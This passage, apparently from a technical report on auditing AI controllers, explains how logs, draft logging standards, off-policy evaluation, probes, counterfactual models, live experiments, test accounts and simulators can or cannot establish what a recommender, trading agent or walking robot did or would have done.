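An auditor needs a second record that the operator doesn't write to catch an invented or missing record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a made-up firm whose AI agent sends emails. The firm's policy requires a person to approve any attachment sent outside the firm. The agent, the server that grants permissions and the mail gateway each keep their own log. For one email, the agent's log contains an approval from its chat window and the gateway's log records delivery, but the permission server's log has no matching grant. If the server's log is complete, this one email disproves the firm's claim that it followed the policy. The firm lost the server's log for the hour in which another email was sent, so the auditor can't reach a verdict on that email and has to name the missing record.

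One good example can prove a violation, but proving compliance requires evidence about every action. Zhao proves, under stated assumptions, that an audit can't support a claim about all of an agent's actions without an independent record that covers them all.

The exchange has such a record for Aiden. The auditor should compare it with RBC's log in both directions. An order at the exchange with no matching decision suggests that RBC's log is incomplete. A logged decision to trade with no matching order suggests that someone invented the entry, unless the override field shows that a filter blocked the trade. To match events, both clocks must be accurate enough and the two logs must share an order number. Even then, the exchange can't confirm Aiden's decisions to wait, its features or its propensities, because the exchange's records contain none of these.

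A user's phone or browser history can confirm which videos YouTube displayed, but not which other videos were candidates. These histories also come only from people who agree to share them, who may differ from other users. A customer's security cameras can confirm that a robot fell, but not what its sensors registered beforehand.

Auditors can also create events, for example by using the service as ordinary customers, and check that the log includes them. If an operator loses 1% of its records at random, an auditor with 300 such events has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. This check detects careless logging better than concealment, because an operator that deletes only its worst incidents would leave all 300 in place.

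### What the draft standards ask for

Two technical standards on AI logging are close to completion. The international one is ISO/IEC 24970, published in Europe as a draft for comment under the title *Artificial intelligence* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025). The European one, CEN's prEN 18229-1, builds on it and ties it to the AI Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for public enquiry. CEN lists May 2027 as the planned publication date. The Act's logging duties start on 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses such as credit scoring, and in August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The listed uses don't include video feeds or order execution, but regulators in other fields could borrow the standards.

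The standards matter because the Act specifies little about what a log must contain. Mahale found that it sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. The Commission has asked the standards bodies for a logging standard that covers everything in the Act's article on logging, but that article doesn't specify what the logs of other systems must contain, and the request doesn't either.

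The table compares the minimum record with the parts of a log entry in the 2025 international draft and with the required contents summarized in *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from VDE, the German electrical engineering association.

| Minimum record | International draft |
|---|---|
| Time | Yes, with precision suited to the event |
| Policy version | A component identifier, but no separate field for the version |
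| Observation | Input features, as an optional part of the entry |
| Actions available | Not named |
| Action chosen | Output values, as an optional part of the entry |
| Propensity | Not named |
| Random seed | Not named |
| Filter or override | Human interventions, errors and fallbacks; no separate fields for proposed and final action |
| Reward components | Not named |
| Next observation | Only if the system happens to log the next input |

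The drafts are better suited to investigating faults than to auditing a policy. The international draft has providers choose which events to log according to risk, and its triggers include errors, unusual inputs and attacks. Suppose a robot's log records only falls, with 40 on wet tiles and 10 on gravel. If the robot crossed wet tiles 100,000 times and gravel 50 times, it fell on 0.04% of the tile crossings and 20% of the gravel crossings. Without records of the uneventful crossings, an auditor can't calculate these rates and could wrongly conclude that the robot is more likely to fall on wet tiles.

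Some of the drafts' requirements go beyond the minimum record. The international draft requires providers to document how accurate their timestamps are and what happens when the log runs out of memory, which helps an auditor tell an accidental gap from a suspicious one. CEN's draft counts an expected change that didn't happen as an event, so a log could include a robot's failure to stop. The CEN draft also defines integrity as accuracy and completeness. A hash chain provides neither, so it would not be enough to prove integrity under that definition.

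The missing fields may take a while to add. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that lets a draft skip the final vote if it does well in its enquiry. The committee then leaves the comments for the next version. If that happens with the logging standard, any requests made in the enquiry for propensities or random seeds will have to wait for the second edition.

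## Can logs show what a different policy would have done?

Regulators often want to know what would have happened if a controller had acted differently, which even a complete and accurate log doesn't record. For example, they might ask whether fewer users would have complained if a video feed had favored calmer videos, or whether RBC's clients would have got better prices if Aiden had traded less aggressively. Off-policy evaluation tries to answer such questions by using data collected under one policy, the logging policy, to estimate how another, the target policy, would perform. The estimate is an average over many users or orders. It is much harder to work out what would have happened to one particular client's order.

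### Three estimators and what they assume

In a hypothetical feed with two items, the logging policy shows item A with probability 0.9 and item B with probability 0.1. Over 1,000 showings, the 900 showings of A draw 45 complaints and the 100 showings of B draw 2, so the complaint rate is 0.047. An auditor wants to know the rate under a target policy that shows A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9.

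Importance sampling weights each logged outcome by how much more often the target policy would have taken that action:

w = π(a | s) / β(a | s)

estimate = (1/n) Σ wᵢrᵢ

Here π is the target policy, β is the logging policy, and r is 1 for a complaint and 0 otherwise. Each showing of A gets a weight of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, and each showing of B gets 0.9/0.1, or 9. The estimate is (45 × 0.11 + 2 × 9)/1,000 = 0.023, about half the current rate. The method works without a model of how users behave, but it assumes that the propensities are correct, that the logging policy sometimes takes every action the target policy would take, and that nothing missing from the log influenced both the action and the outcome.

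The drawback is that a few records carry most of the weight. The effective sample size measures this:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / 8,111 ≈ 123

So the 1,000 records give about as much information as 123 showings under the target policy. The two complaints about B account for 0.018 of the 0.023 estimate, and a third complaint would have raised it to 0.032. The 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.048 and includes the current rate, so the auditor can't yet conclude that the target policy would do better.

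The direct method replaces the weights with a model. The auditor fits q̂(s, a), a prediction of the outcome of each action in each situation, and averages it over the target policy's choices:

estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | sᵢ) q̂(sᵢ, a)

With the observed rates of 5% and 2%, this gives 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.023 again. For a controller that acts over many steps, q̂ predicts the total reward from taking action a and following the target policy afterwards, and the auditor averages over starting situations. The method doesn't need propensities, but it assumes the model is right, and any error in the model carries over into the estimate.

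The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses the weights to correct it:

estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a | sᵢ) q̂(sᵢ, a) + wᵢ(rᵢ − q̂(sᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

Suppose the model wrongly predicts a 4% complaint rate for both items, so the direct method returns 0.04. The log contains 9 more complaints about A than the model predicted and 2 fewer about B. The correction is therefore (9 × 0.11 − 2 × 9)/1,000 = −0.017, which brings the estimate back to 0.023. The corrected estimate is right on average if either the model or the propensities are right.

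Rawat tested this in a simulated home-visiting program for families, using 500 records of 16 decisions each. When the model was wrong and the propensities were right, the direct method was off by 0.38 on average and the doubly robust estimator by 0.02. When the propensities were wrong and the model was right, the doubly robust estimator's average error was still small, but its typical error in a single run rose from 0.76 to 6.42. A form of importance sampling with the same wrong propensities overestimated the result by 79, on a score that can't exceed 16. An auditor who has to guess the propensities should therefore put little trust in any estimate that relies on them.

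### Why long sequences defeat the weights

For a controller that acts many times, importance sampling multiplies the weights of all the steps in a trajectory. In the two-item feed, the mean squared weight is 8.11 for a single showing and 8.11¹⁰, or about 1.2 billion, for ten showings in a row. The effective sample size is roughly the number of logged trajectories divided by this mean, so the auditor would need over a billion logged trajectories of ten showings to match a single one from the target policy. The number is this large because the target policy shows B ten times in a row about 35% of the time, while the logging policy does so once in ten billion trajectories.

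An example in Rawat's survey shows how inaccurate an importance sampling estimate can be when few logged histories match the target policy. The log holds twelve histories of a machine whose owner decides four times whether to replace its engine, flipping a coin each time. The target policy follows a fixed rule based on mileage. Only one history matches that rule at every step, so importance sampling gives it a weight of 2⁴, or 16, and gives the other eleven zero. The resulting estimate, based entirely on that one history, is 2.97, while the correct value is 2.05. Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the actions taken up to that point, so it can also use parts of the other histories, and its estimate is 1.84.

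Estimates from the log can also understate the problem. In the home-visiting simulation, Rawat calculated the exact variance of the weights, which rose from 2.8 for four decisions to 5.8 billion for 64. Rawat then estimated the same variance from 100,000 simulated records, and the estimate for 64 decisions was lower than the one for 32, because the sequences with enormous weights were so rare that none appeared in the records. For the same reason, an auditor who calculates an effective sample size from a log of long trajectories can get a misleadingly high number.

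If the recorded state contains everything that affects what happens next, the auditor can avoid the multiplication by weighting each step by how often the two policies reach that state, regardless of the path that led there. In the same simulation, the variance of these weights was only about 6 at 64 decisions. But a recorded state often leaves something out, such as a user's mood or other traders' plans, and then the estimate can be biased.

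Sometimes no estimator can reliably determine a different policy's value from logs. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) constructs two environments, one where the target policy's value is 0 and one where it is 1. Only a fraction p of logged trajectories contains any observation that differs between them. With n trajectories, the best possible test picks the wrong environment with probability ½(1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million, the chance of error with 100,000 trajectories is 45%, compared with 50% for guessing at random.

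### What the log has to cover

All three estimators depend on coverage, the condition that the logs contain every kind of situation and action that the target policy would produce. Coverage fails most clearly when the logging policy is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same situation. Suppose the two-item feed had always shown A, with the same 5% complaint rate. Importance sampling would then estimate 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 for the target policy. The estimate would be the same whether 2% or 50% of viewers would have complained about B, because B never appears in the log.

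Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, prove that importance sampling leaves out exactly the part of the outcome that comes from actions the logging policy never takes. Their concern is underestimating sales, but in an audit the outcome is often a harm, and underestimating it makes an untested policy look safe. The direct method still gives an estimate, but only by guessing the effects of actions the logging policy never takes from data on the actions it does take.

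Deterministic logging is common. Tanaka and colleagues say that large commercial systems often avoid random choices because exploring a huge catalog is inefficient and risky. Online ad auctions are deterministic by design, since the highest bidder always wins, and *Breaking Determinism* (2025) points out that randomizing them is often impractical for businesses. A deterministic target policy is less of a problem, because the auditor can evaluate it as long as the logging policy sometimes made the choices the target policy would make, as happened with the coin flips in the engine example.

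Tanaka and colleagues suggest using the randomness of users' clicks instead, since people don't always click on the same items even when a site always shows the same ranked list. Their estimator weights each outcome by the ratio of click probabilities under the two policies. In their three-item example, users click on one item 20% of the time under the old ranking and 48% of the time under the new one, so each logged click on it gets a weight of 2.4. The method needs estimates of the click probabilities, and it assumes that what a user does after clicking depends only on the item, not on its neighbors in the list. It doesn't work for items that the old policy never listed, which would rule out nearly everything in a catalog of several million videos.

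A regulator could require the operator to make some choices at random. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) proves that if nobody knows which target policy an auditor will ask about, choosing uniformly at random minimizes the worst-case error of importance sampling. But users would get many items they don't want, and the error could still be very high.

Even a fully random log can miss the situations that matter, as Rawat found in the simulated shop whose customers compare each discount with past ones. Rawat ranked six pricing policies using three kinds of log, each with 500 trajectories. The first came from random discounts. The second came from the shop's current policy, which maximized immediate profit but sometimes chose at random. The third came from a mix of seven past policies. The table gives the correlation between the estimated and true rankings, where 1 is a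 perfect match and 0 is no better than chance.

| Source of the log | Direct method | Doubly robust | Per-decision importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random discounts | −0.04 | 0.05 | −0.30 |
| Current policy with some random choices | −0.33 | −0.17 | −0.65 |
| Seven past policies | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

The random log contained every discount but few customers who expected almost no discount. Because the discounts averaged out, customers nearly always came to expect a medium one. The best policy hardly ever discounts, so its customers expect almost nothing. In three quarters of the situations it produced, expectations were below the 1st percentile of the random log. The direct method had to extrapolate to those situations, and it undervalued the best policy. When Rawat picked the policy that the direct method rated highest, the loss compared with the best policy averaged 0.21 units,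 about the same as picking one of the six at random. With the log from seven past policies, the average loss fell to 0.04. Importance sampling also failed on the random log, but because its effective sample size was only about two out of 500 for most of the policies.

An auditor should therefore ask for logs from several past versions of a controller, each with its own propensities, and not just a large log from the current one. The simulation probably overstates the benefit of this approach, though, because four of the six candidate policies were closely related to at least one of the seven past policies. For a newly trained policy that was not closely related to any of them, the effective sample size was still only 1.5, although the direct method estimated the policy's value well.

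### Causes that the log leaves out

Even a log that covers every situation can lead to a wrong estimate if an unrecorded factor influenced both the action and the outcome, a problem statisticians call hidden confounding. Suppose that staff at the two-item feed showed B only to the 100 most patient users and didn't record this. Suppose also that the choice of item doesn't affect whether any user complains. The log would be the same as before, with 2 complaints from 100 showings of B, and the estimate would again be 0.023, but the true complaint rate would be 0.047 under any policy.

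Confounding is easier to rule out for controllers than for people. If the log contains every input the policy received and the probability it assigned to the action it chose, the only other influence on that choice was a random draw independent of the user. Confounding is again a problem when the log omits an input, staff override the controller, or people made the logged decisions, as in records of human driving.

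*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) shows that even slight confounding can heavily bias an estimate if it affects every decision, because small effects can add up over a sequence. If it affects only one decision, the paper's method can still give worst-case bounds. More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, because several answers fit the log equally well. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, therefore compute a range of possible values, given an assumed limit on how strong the hidden influence is. An auditor can raise that limit step by step and see how fast the range widens. However, *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) finds that existing methods give extremely wide ranges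 when the hidden factor persists over time, as a user's temperament would.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, built an example in which standard methods gave the worse policy a higher score. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis under a near-optimal treatment policy, removed glucose levels and diabetes status from the log, and trained a new policy on the remaining data. The new policy scored higher than the old one under both a version of importance sampling and a learned model of the patients, but it did worse when they ran it in the simulator.

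One remedy is to find a recorded factor that influences the action but affects the outcome only through the action. For a controller that staff sometimes override, the policy's random draw might be such a factor. In another of Rawat's pricing simulations, this approach removed most of the bias but made the estimates noisier.

### Filling the gaps with probes

When the logs have gaps, the auditor can ask to run some trials, or probes, with the controller. The hard part is choosing them, since each one costs money and may affect real people. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, turn this choice into an optimization problem. They start from a policy's occupancy, d(s, a), which is the share of its steps that it spends taking action a in state s, with later steps discounted by γ. If q is the occupancy of the logs and probes combined, their mismatch score is

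Ψ(q) = Σ d(s, a)² / q(s, a)

where d belongs to the target policy and the sum runs over all states and actions. The score is 1 when the data match the target policy exactly, and it grows without limit as the data for something the target policy does approach zero. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the mean squared error of the estimate is at most a constant times Ψ/n, where n is the number of trajectories.

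In the two-item feed, the score is 0.1²/0.9 + 0.9²/0.1 = 8.11, the same as the mean squared weight. Now let the auditor add 250 probes that all show B. The data then contain 900 showings of A and 350 of B, or 72% and 28%, and the score falls to

0.1²/0.72 + 0.9²/0.28 = 2.91

The effective sample size rises from 123 to 430. Ordinary logging would need about 2,500 more showings to achieve the same improvement. Running the target policy for 250 showings would lower the score only to 3.13, because 25 of them would show A, which the log already covers well.

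The feed can show B at any moment, but many controllers can't go straight to the situation an auditor wants to test. To see how a robot handles a wet landing at the top of a staircase, the auditor has to get it up the stairs first. Li and colleagues therefore allow only occupancies x that satisfy, for every state s,

Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ)ρ₀(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) P(s′, a′, s)

where the last sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′. The left side is the time spent in s. The right side is the time that comes from starting there plus the time that comes from arriving there from other states. Some policy can produce any occupancy that meets this condition, so the auditor can find the best one and then work out which actions the probes should take.

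In practice the auditor has to estimate both P and the target policy's occupancy from the log. Li and colleagues spread the probes over three rounds, updating the estimates and choosing new probes after each one. They tested the method on a 15-cell grid with a wall, a simulated lunar lander, and a driving policy in Waymo's simulator, where the logs came from human drivers. The table gives the typical (root mean squared) error of the estimated return for one setting of each test. Random probing meant choosing every action at random on the grid, and in the other two tests following the logging policy 80% of the time and acting at random otherwise.

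| Test | Logs alone | Partly or fully random probes | Probes that run the target policy | Designed probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 100 logged trajectories and 5 probes (true value 3.0) | 2.97 | 2.91 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Lunar lander, 1,000 and 50 (true value about 14) | 11.0 | 12.7 | 8.7 | 5.3 |
| Driving, 1,000 and 50 | 0.038 | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.011 |

In the lunar lander tests, the error of the logs-only estimate rose slightly when the log grew from 1,000 to 5,000 trajectories from the same policy. Designed probes did not always give the smallest error either. Running the target policy did better in one of the seven driving settings, with 500 logged trajectories and 100 probes. An error of 5.3 on a true value of 14 is also too large for most regulatory decisions, and reducing the lander error much below that took 200 probes.

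The method has two limits that matter for safety audits. First, it is designed to estimate the average accurately, so it doesn't target rare disasters that barely change the average. Li and colleagues leave estimates of the worst outcomes to future work. Second, someone has to run the probes. Li and colleagues ran their driving probes in a simulator, and an auditor doing the same would have to show that the simulator was realistic. On a live feed, each probe would involve showing a real person an item that the auditor chose.

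### What would have happened in one case

Suppose a user of the two-item feed saw A, complained, and asks the regulator whether B would have avoided the problem. Even if the auditor knows that exactly 50 of 1,000 similar users would complain about A and 20 about B, the auditor doesn't know how many would complain about both. If all 20 would also complain about A, there is a 40% chance that this user would have complained about B as well. If none would, the chance is zero. So the probability that B would have avoided the complaint is between 60% and 100%. For a user who saw B and complained, the probability that A would have avoided the complaint could be anything from 0% to 100%.

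Neither a larger log nor a randomized experiment can narrow these ranges, because nobody can observe the same user at the same moment with both items. Off-policy evaluation can estimate the average effect of switching policies because that average doesn't depend on the overlap, but an answer about one event does. The distinction matters in law because, as Oberst and Sontag note, a malpractice claim requires proof that the injury would not have happened "but for" the mistake.

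To answer such a question, the auditor needs a structural causal model. This treats the next state as a fixed function of the current state, the action and some random noise, which stands for everything else that affected the result. The auditor then works in three steps:

1. Infer which values of the noise are consistent with what happened.
2. Replace the action, or the whole policy, with the alternative.
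3. Run the model forward with the same noise.

Many causal models fit the same data. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four possible outcomes. One action leads to them with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and another with probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Someone took the first action and got outcome 2. Under one causal model, the second action would certainly have led to outcome 3, and under another, to outcome 4. Both models predict the same probabilities for each action, so no data can distinguish them.

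Oberst and Sontag respond by adding an assumption they call counterfactual stability. Under this assumption, if outcome i occurred, a different action could have led to outcome j only if it multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than that of i. This rules out outcome 3 in the example, because the second action makes it less likely and leaves the probability of outcome 2 unchanged. They then choose a model that meets this condition, the Gumbel-max model, which adds random noise to the logarithm of each outcome's probability and picks the outcome with the highest total. The assumption is plausible, but they acknowledge that data can't test it.

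Counterfactual probabilities depend on the model used to calculate them. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) describes a small process in which a state leads to one of two outcomes, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. The paper examines how likely each outcome would have been, given what was observed from a different state. The Gumbel-max model gives 0.35 and 0.65. With no assumptions beyond the data, each probability could be anything from 0 to 1. The probabilities are exactly 0.4 and 0.6 under two assumptions together: counterfactual stability, and a condition that not observing a possible outcome can't make it more likely in the alternative case.

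A follow-up, *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026), keeps these two conditions and also allows for errors in the estimated probabilities. In a grid world, it bounds the return that a better policy would have earned on 100 recorded paths. When the probabilities were estimated from 10,000 trajectories, the lower and upper bounds averaged 183 and 398. With a million trajectories, they averaged 241 and 389. Even with every probability known exactly, they averaged 249 and 387, and more data can't close that remaining gap.

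Relying on one causal model can mislead an accident investigation. In the same work, Lally and colleagues looked for the smallest number of actions that would have had to change to reach a better result. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated this number. An investigator who trusted it might report that one different decision would have prevented a crash, even though two would have been needed under other models that fit the data equally well.

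Estimates of what would have happened in individual cases can still help an auditor decide which cases to examine. About 10% of the patients in the sepsis simulation died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. Oberst and Sontag examined one of these patients, including glucose readings that had been left out of the model. They found that the model's estimate was wrong and that the policy had a flaw, since it would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low.

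For the client who complained about Aiden's trades last March, the answer depends on the size of the order. If it was tiny compared with the market, the auditor can reasonably assume that prices would have moved the same way whatever Aiden did, and calculate what a different trading schedule would have cost. A large order can move the price, so the auditor would need a model of how other traders would have reacted, and should give the client a range of estimates and the assumptions behind them.

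## What can trials, simulators and test accounts show?

When an auditor can't answer a question from the logs, they can create new data by changing something and watching what the controller does. There are four main ways to do this.

| Method | What stays the same | What the auditor changes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized live experiment | The mix of users, orders or robots in each group, apart from chance | The version or setting that each one gets | The operator's cooperation, or a setting that users can change themselves |
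| Test accounts | The account's instructions or its history | One signal, such as age, or one habit | Ordinary user accounts |
| Simulation | The policy and every condition the auditor leaves alone | Floors, weather, other traders, or the policy itself | A working copy of the controller, and a simulator |
| Paired replay | Everything up to a saved moment | One action or setting after that moment | A controller and a simulator that can return to exactly the same moment |

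Trials, simulators and test accounts can all count as evidence in a European platform audit. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Doing Audits Right?* that the audit rules under the Digital Services Act define a test as "measurements, experiments or other checks".

### Live experiments

A randomized live experiment assigns each user a version of the controller at random. Any other differences between the groups, including ones nobody recorded, are then due to chance, so hidden confounding is no longer a problem.

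Operators run such experiments all the time, but outsiders occasionally can too. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited American users through a polling firm, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About 85% of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey said they had mostly or always used their assigned feed. The researchers compared people by assigned feed, whether or not they used it, which keeps the comparison fair but tends to understate the effect of using a feed.

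Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved an index of their political views by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that the algorithm led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following after it was switched off. An auditor who had tested only switching the algorithm off could easily have concluded that it didn't affect anyone's views.

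Live experiments need many people to detect small or rare effects. With about 600 people in each group, the estimated effect on one survey answer was 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 10.2. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in a harm from p₁ to p₂, each group needs roughly

n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. If the harm doubles from one user in 10,000 to two, that comes to about 235,000 people per group.

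An experiment on some users also can't show what happens when everyone gets the new version. If a feed rewards sensational headlines for only 1% of readers, editors have little reason to write them. In trading, two versions of Aiden that buy the same share at the same time affect each other's prices. RBC could instead use one version for all orders on randomly chosen days, but it would have only one independent result per day. Auditors also shouldn't randomly assign customers a robot they suspect is unsafe, such as one that may fall down stairs.

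### Test accounts

A test account, often called a sock puppet, is an account that the auditor controls and uses to imitate a user. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) lists the use of such accounts among six audit methods for regulators.

It is hard to separate a platform's response to real users' age from its response to their habits. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, separated the two by running 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days in November 2024. A language model, GPT-4o, decided whether each account would like a post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The model followed one of 14 written personas, each shared by 80 accounts. For each persona, 20 accounts kept the original age, gender and location, and three other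 groups of 20 each had one of those signals changed. Since all 80 accounts had the same instructions, any difference between the groups beyond chance must have started with X's response to the changed signal.

None of the 18 effects the researchers tested was statistically significant when averaged over all the personas, after correction for the number of tests. But when they allowed the effects to differ between personas, they found evidence of an effect on all six outcomes, such as the share of toxic posts. The effects went in opposite directions for different personas and largely cancelled out, so an audit that reports only averages can miss discrimination against a particular group. The experiment was too small to show which groups X treated differently, though. Of 252 individual effects, 26 were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 13.

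Test accounts can also replay a real person's viewing history. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, had four accounts watch the same 60 videos that a real person had watched. One account then continued with that person's next 60 videos, while the others picked from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the top one. The researchers did this for 125 viewing histories and repeated most of the runs, because YouTube gives identical accounts different recommendations. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the recommendations, because they also had some influence on which videos the real people chose.

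Both designs need only ordinary accounts, but platforms try to detect and suspend fake ones. Morosini and colleagues added humanlike delays and matched each account's internet address to its supposed location. A regulator could order the platform not to suspend the test accounts, but the platform would then know which accounts they were and could treat them better than others.

Test accounts are usually new and simple. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, used accounts with a single interest each and collected its main data over ten days. The results can also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits, using about nine person-months of work, and found that the situation had changed significantly in three years. Morosini and colleagues suggest that regulators could run standard sets of accounts, which would make audits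 easier to repeat and compare.

The most important limitation of test accounts is that they don't react as real users do. They can measure what X shows people, but it took a survey of real users to find out whether it changes their views. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), which used test accounts to study TikTok's user controls, notes that a change an audit can detect may still fall short of what users expect. An account with fixed instructions also can't form a habit over several months. For example, a scripted customer in Rawat's simulated shop would never have come to expect discounts. Even a thousand accounts are too few to change what video makers produce.

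### Simulators and the sim-to-real gap

In a simulator, the auditor can put a controller in dangerous situations without hurting anyone, and can change one condition while keeping the rest the same. But a controller may perform differently in use than in simulation, a difference called the sim-to-real gap. The simulated floor may have the wrong friction, the motors may respond too quickly, or the simulated people may behave too predictably. In a market simulator built from historical prices, other traders can't react to Aiden's orders, because the traders in the historical data never saw them.

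Test results from the operator's own simulator need extra care, because training rewards a policy for whatever works in that simulator, including anything that works only because of an error in it. An auditor who tests the policy in the same simulator will see the same false success.

Before relying on a simulator, the auditor should compare it with field logs:

1. Set aside logs that nobody used to build or tune the simulator.
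2. Put the simulator in a logged situation, apply the action that the controller carried out, and compare the simulated next observation with the logged one.
3. Run the same policy version from many logged starting points and compare how often falls, delays and other outcomes occur. Individual paths needn't match, because tiny differences grow over time.
4. Repeat the comparison separately for each condition that matters to the audit.
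5. Check that the simulator reproduces a known difference, such as a drop in falls after a software update.

The fourth step matters because a good overall match can hide a large error. The robot in the earlier example fell on 40 of 100,000 crossings of wet tiles and 10 of 50 crossings of gravel. A simulator that produced 40 falls on the tiles and one on the gravel would give an overall rate of 0.04%, close to the true 0.05%, but would understate the fall rate on gravel by a factor of ten.

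The logs must also include periods when the controller performed poorly. In *When Is a Learned Command Adapter Worth It?*, Li (2026) built a model to predict how a legged robot would move in response to commands. When trained only on high-quality stretches of walking, the model predicted sideways movement less accurately than always guessing the average. Auditors most need to check a simulator's accuracy during serious failures, but they can check it least well there because real logs contain few of them.

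### Paired replay

Two simulated runs can turn out differently just by luck. Paired replay removes most of that luck by returning to the same saved moment, changing one thing, and comparing what follows. The gain comes from the covariance term in

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Suppose the energy a robot uses varies between runs with a standard deviation of 40 joules. If an auditor compares two settings using independent runs, the variance of the difference in energy use is 1,600 + 1,600 = 3,200. If the runs are paired and have a correlation of 0.95, the variance falls to 160, so the auditor needs only a twentieth as many runs for the same precision.

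The saved moment has to include everything that affects what happens next. Li found that the simulator's built-in reset didn't restore the policy's record of its recent observations and actions. Li therefore reran each episode from the beginning to the chosen moment and confirmed that the robot's observations matched exactly. An auditor can then see what would have happened in a single case, although the result holds only in the simulator.

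### A counterfactual audit of walking robots

Li's July 2026 audit is a good model for this kind of work. It covers frozen policies that make robots walk at a commanded speed and direction. An operator might add a learned adapter that adjusts the commands to suit the situation and save energy. Li asked whether the adapter would do better than one fixed setting, such as always scaling the command to 90%.

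An earlier comparison by Li shows why the fixed setting matters. On the Go2, a four-legged robot, a rule-based adapter reduced mechanical work by 5.1% compared with normal commands. The fixed 90% setting reduced it by 6.1% and finished slightly sooner, but reached the target a little less often (78% of attempts, against 80%).

The main audit worked as follows:

1. Li simulated robots walking to targets on rough ground and chose 48 moments from each of 20 independent sets of runs, 960 in all.
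2. At each moment, the simulator tried seven commands: the normal one, two slower ones, two with a different heading and two with a different turning rate. Each lasted about a third of a second, and normal control then finished the run.
3. Li recorded the total mechanical work, the time taken and whether the robot reached its target. A command broke the limits if it turned a success into a failure or made the rest of the run more than 10% longer.
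4. The adapter learned from some of the sets which command to choose, using only what the robot could observe, and Li tested it on the others.

Li compared the adapter with the best fixed setting, chosen without looking at the test results, and with a random mixture. The mixture used the same commands as the adapter, in the same proportions, but at random moments. If slowing down saves work everywhere, an adapter that slows the robot a third of the time will seem well timed, but the random mixture will save just as much.

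Li would approve the adapter only if 95% confidence intervals showed that it saved more than 1% over each alternative and that limits were broken in no more than 5% of cases. The decision was "no-go" if an interval ruled out one of these conditions and "abstain" if the intervals were inconclusive, because weak evidence doesn't prove that an adapter is useless. Li calculated the intervals by resampling the 20 sets 200 times and retraining the adapter each time.

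| Robot, and what controlled it up to each moment | Saving over fixed setting | Saving over random mixture | Limits broken | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go2, normal commands | 0.60% (−0.18 to 1.22) | 0.53% (−0.30 to 0.78) | 2.1% (0.8 to 5.5) | No-go |
| Go2, rule-based adapter | 1.34% (0.63 to 2.03) | 0.82% (0.09 to 1.28) | 4.0% (1.8 to 6.3) | Abstain |
| Go2, planning program | 0.70% (−0.08 to 1.73) | 0.64% (−0.07 to 1.20) | 3.3% (1.2 to 5.7) | Abstain |
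| H1 humanoid, normal commands | −0.35% (−0.81 to 0.71) | 0.12% (−0.19 to 0.67) | 1.7% (0.0 to 2.7) | No-go |

The learned adapter clearly beat the fixed setting in only one of the four cases, and not by the required margin. More data probably wouldn't have changed the decision to a "go", because the estimated saving over the random mixture was itself below 1%. On the humanoid, the adapter saved 0.16% compared with normal commands but did slightly worse than the fixed setting, so an audit that left out the fixed setting would have reported only the small benefit.

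In a smaller test with three speeds, picking the best acceptable speed with hindsight would have saved 5.2%, but a learned adapter saved only 0.55% more than its random mixture. The adapter's predictions of how each speed would change the work were off by 11.6% on average, too inaccurate to find savings of that size.

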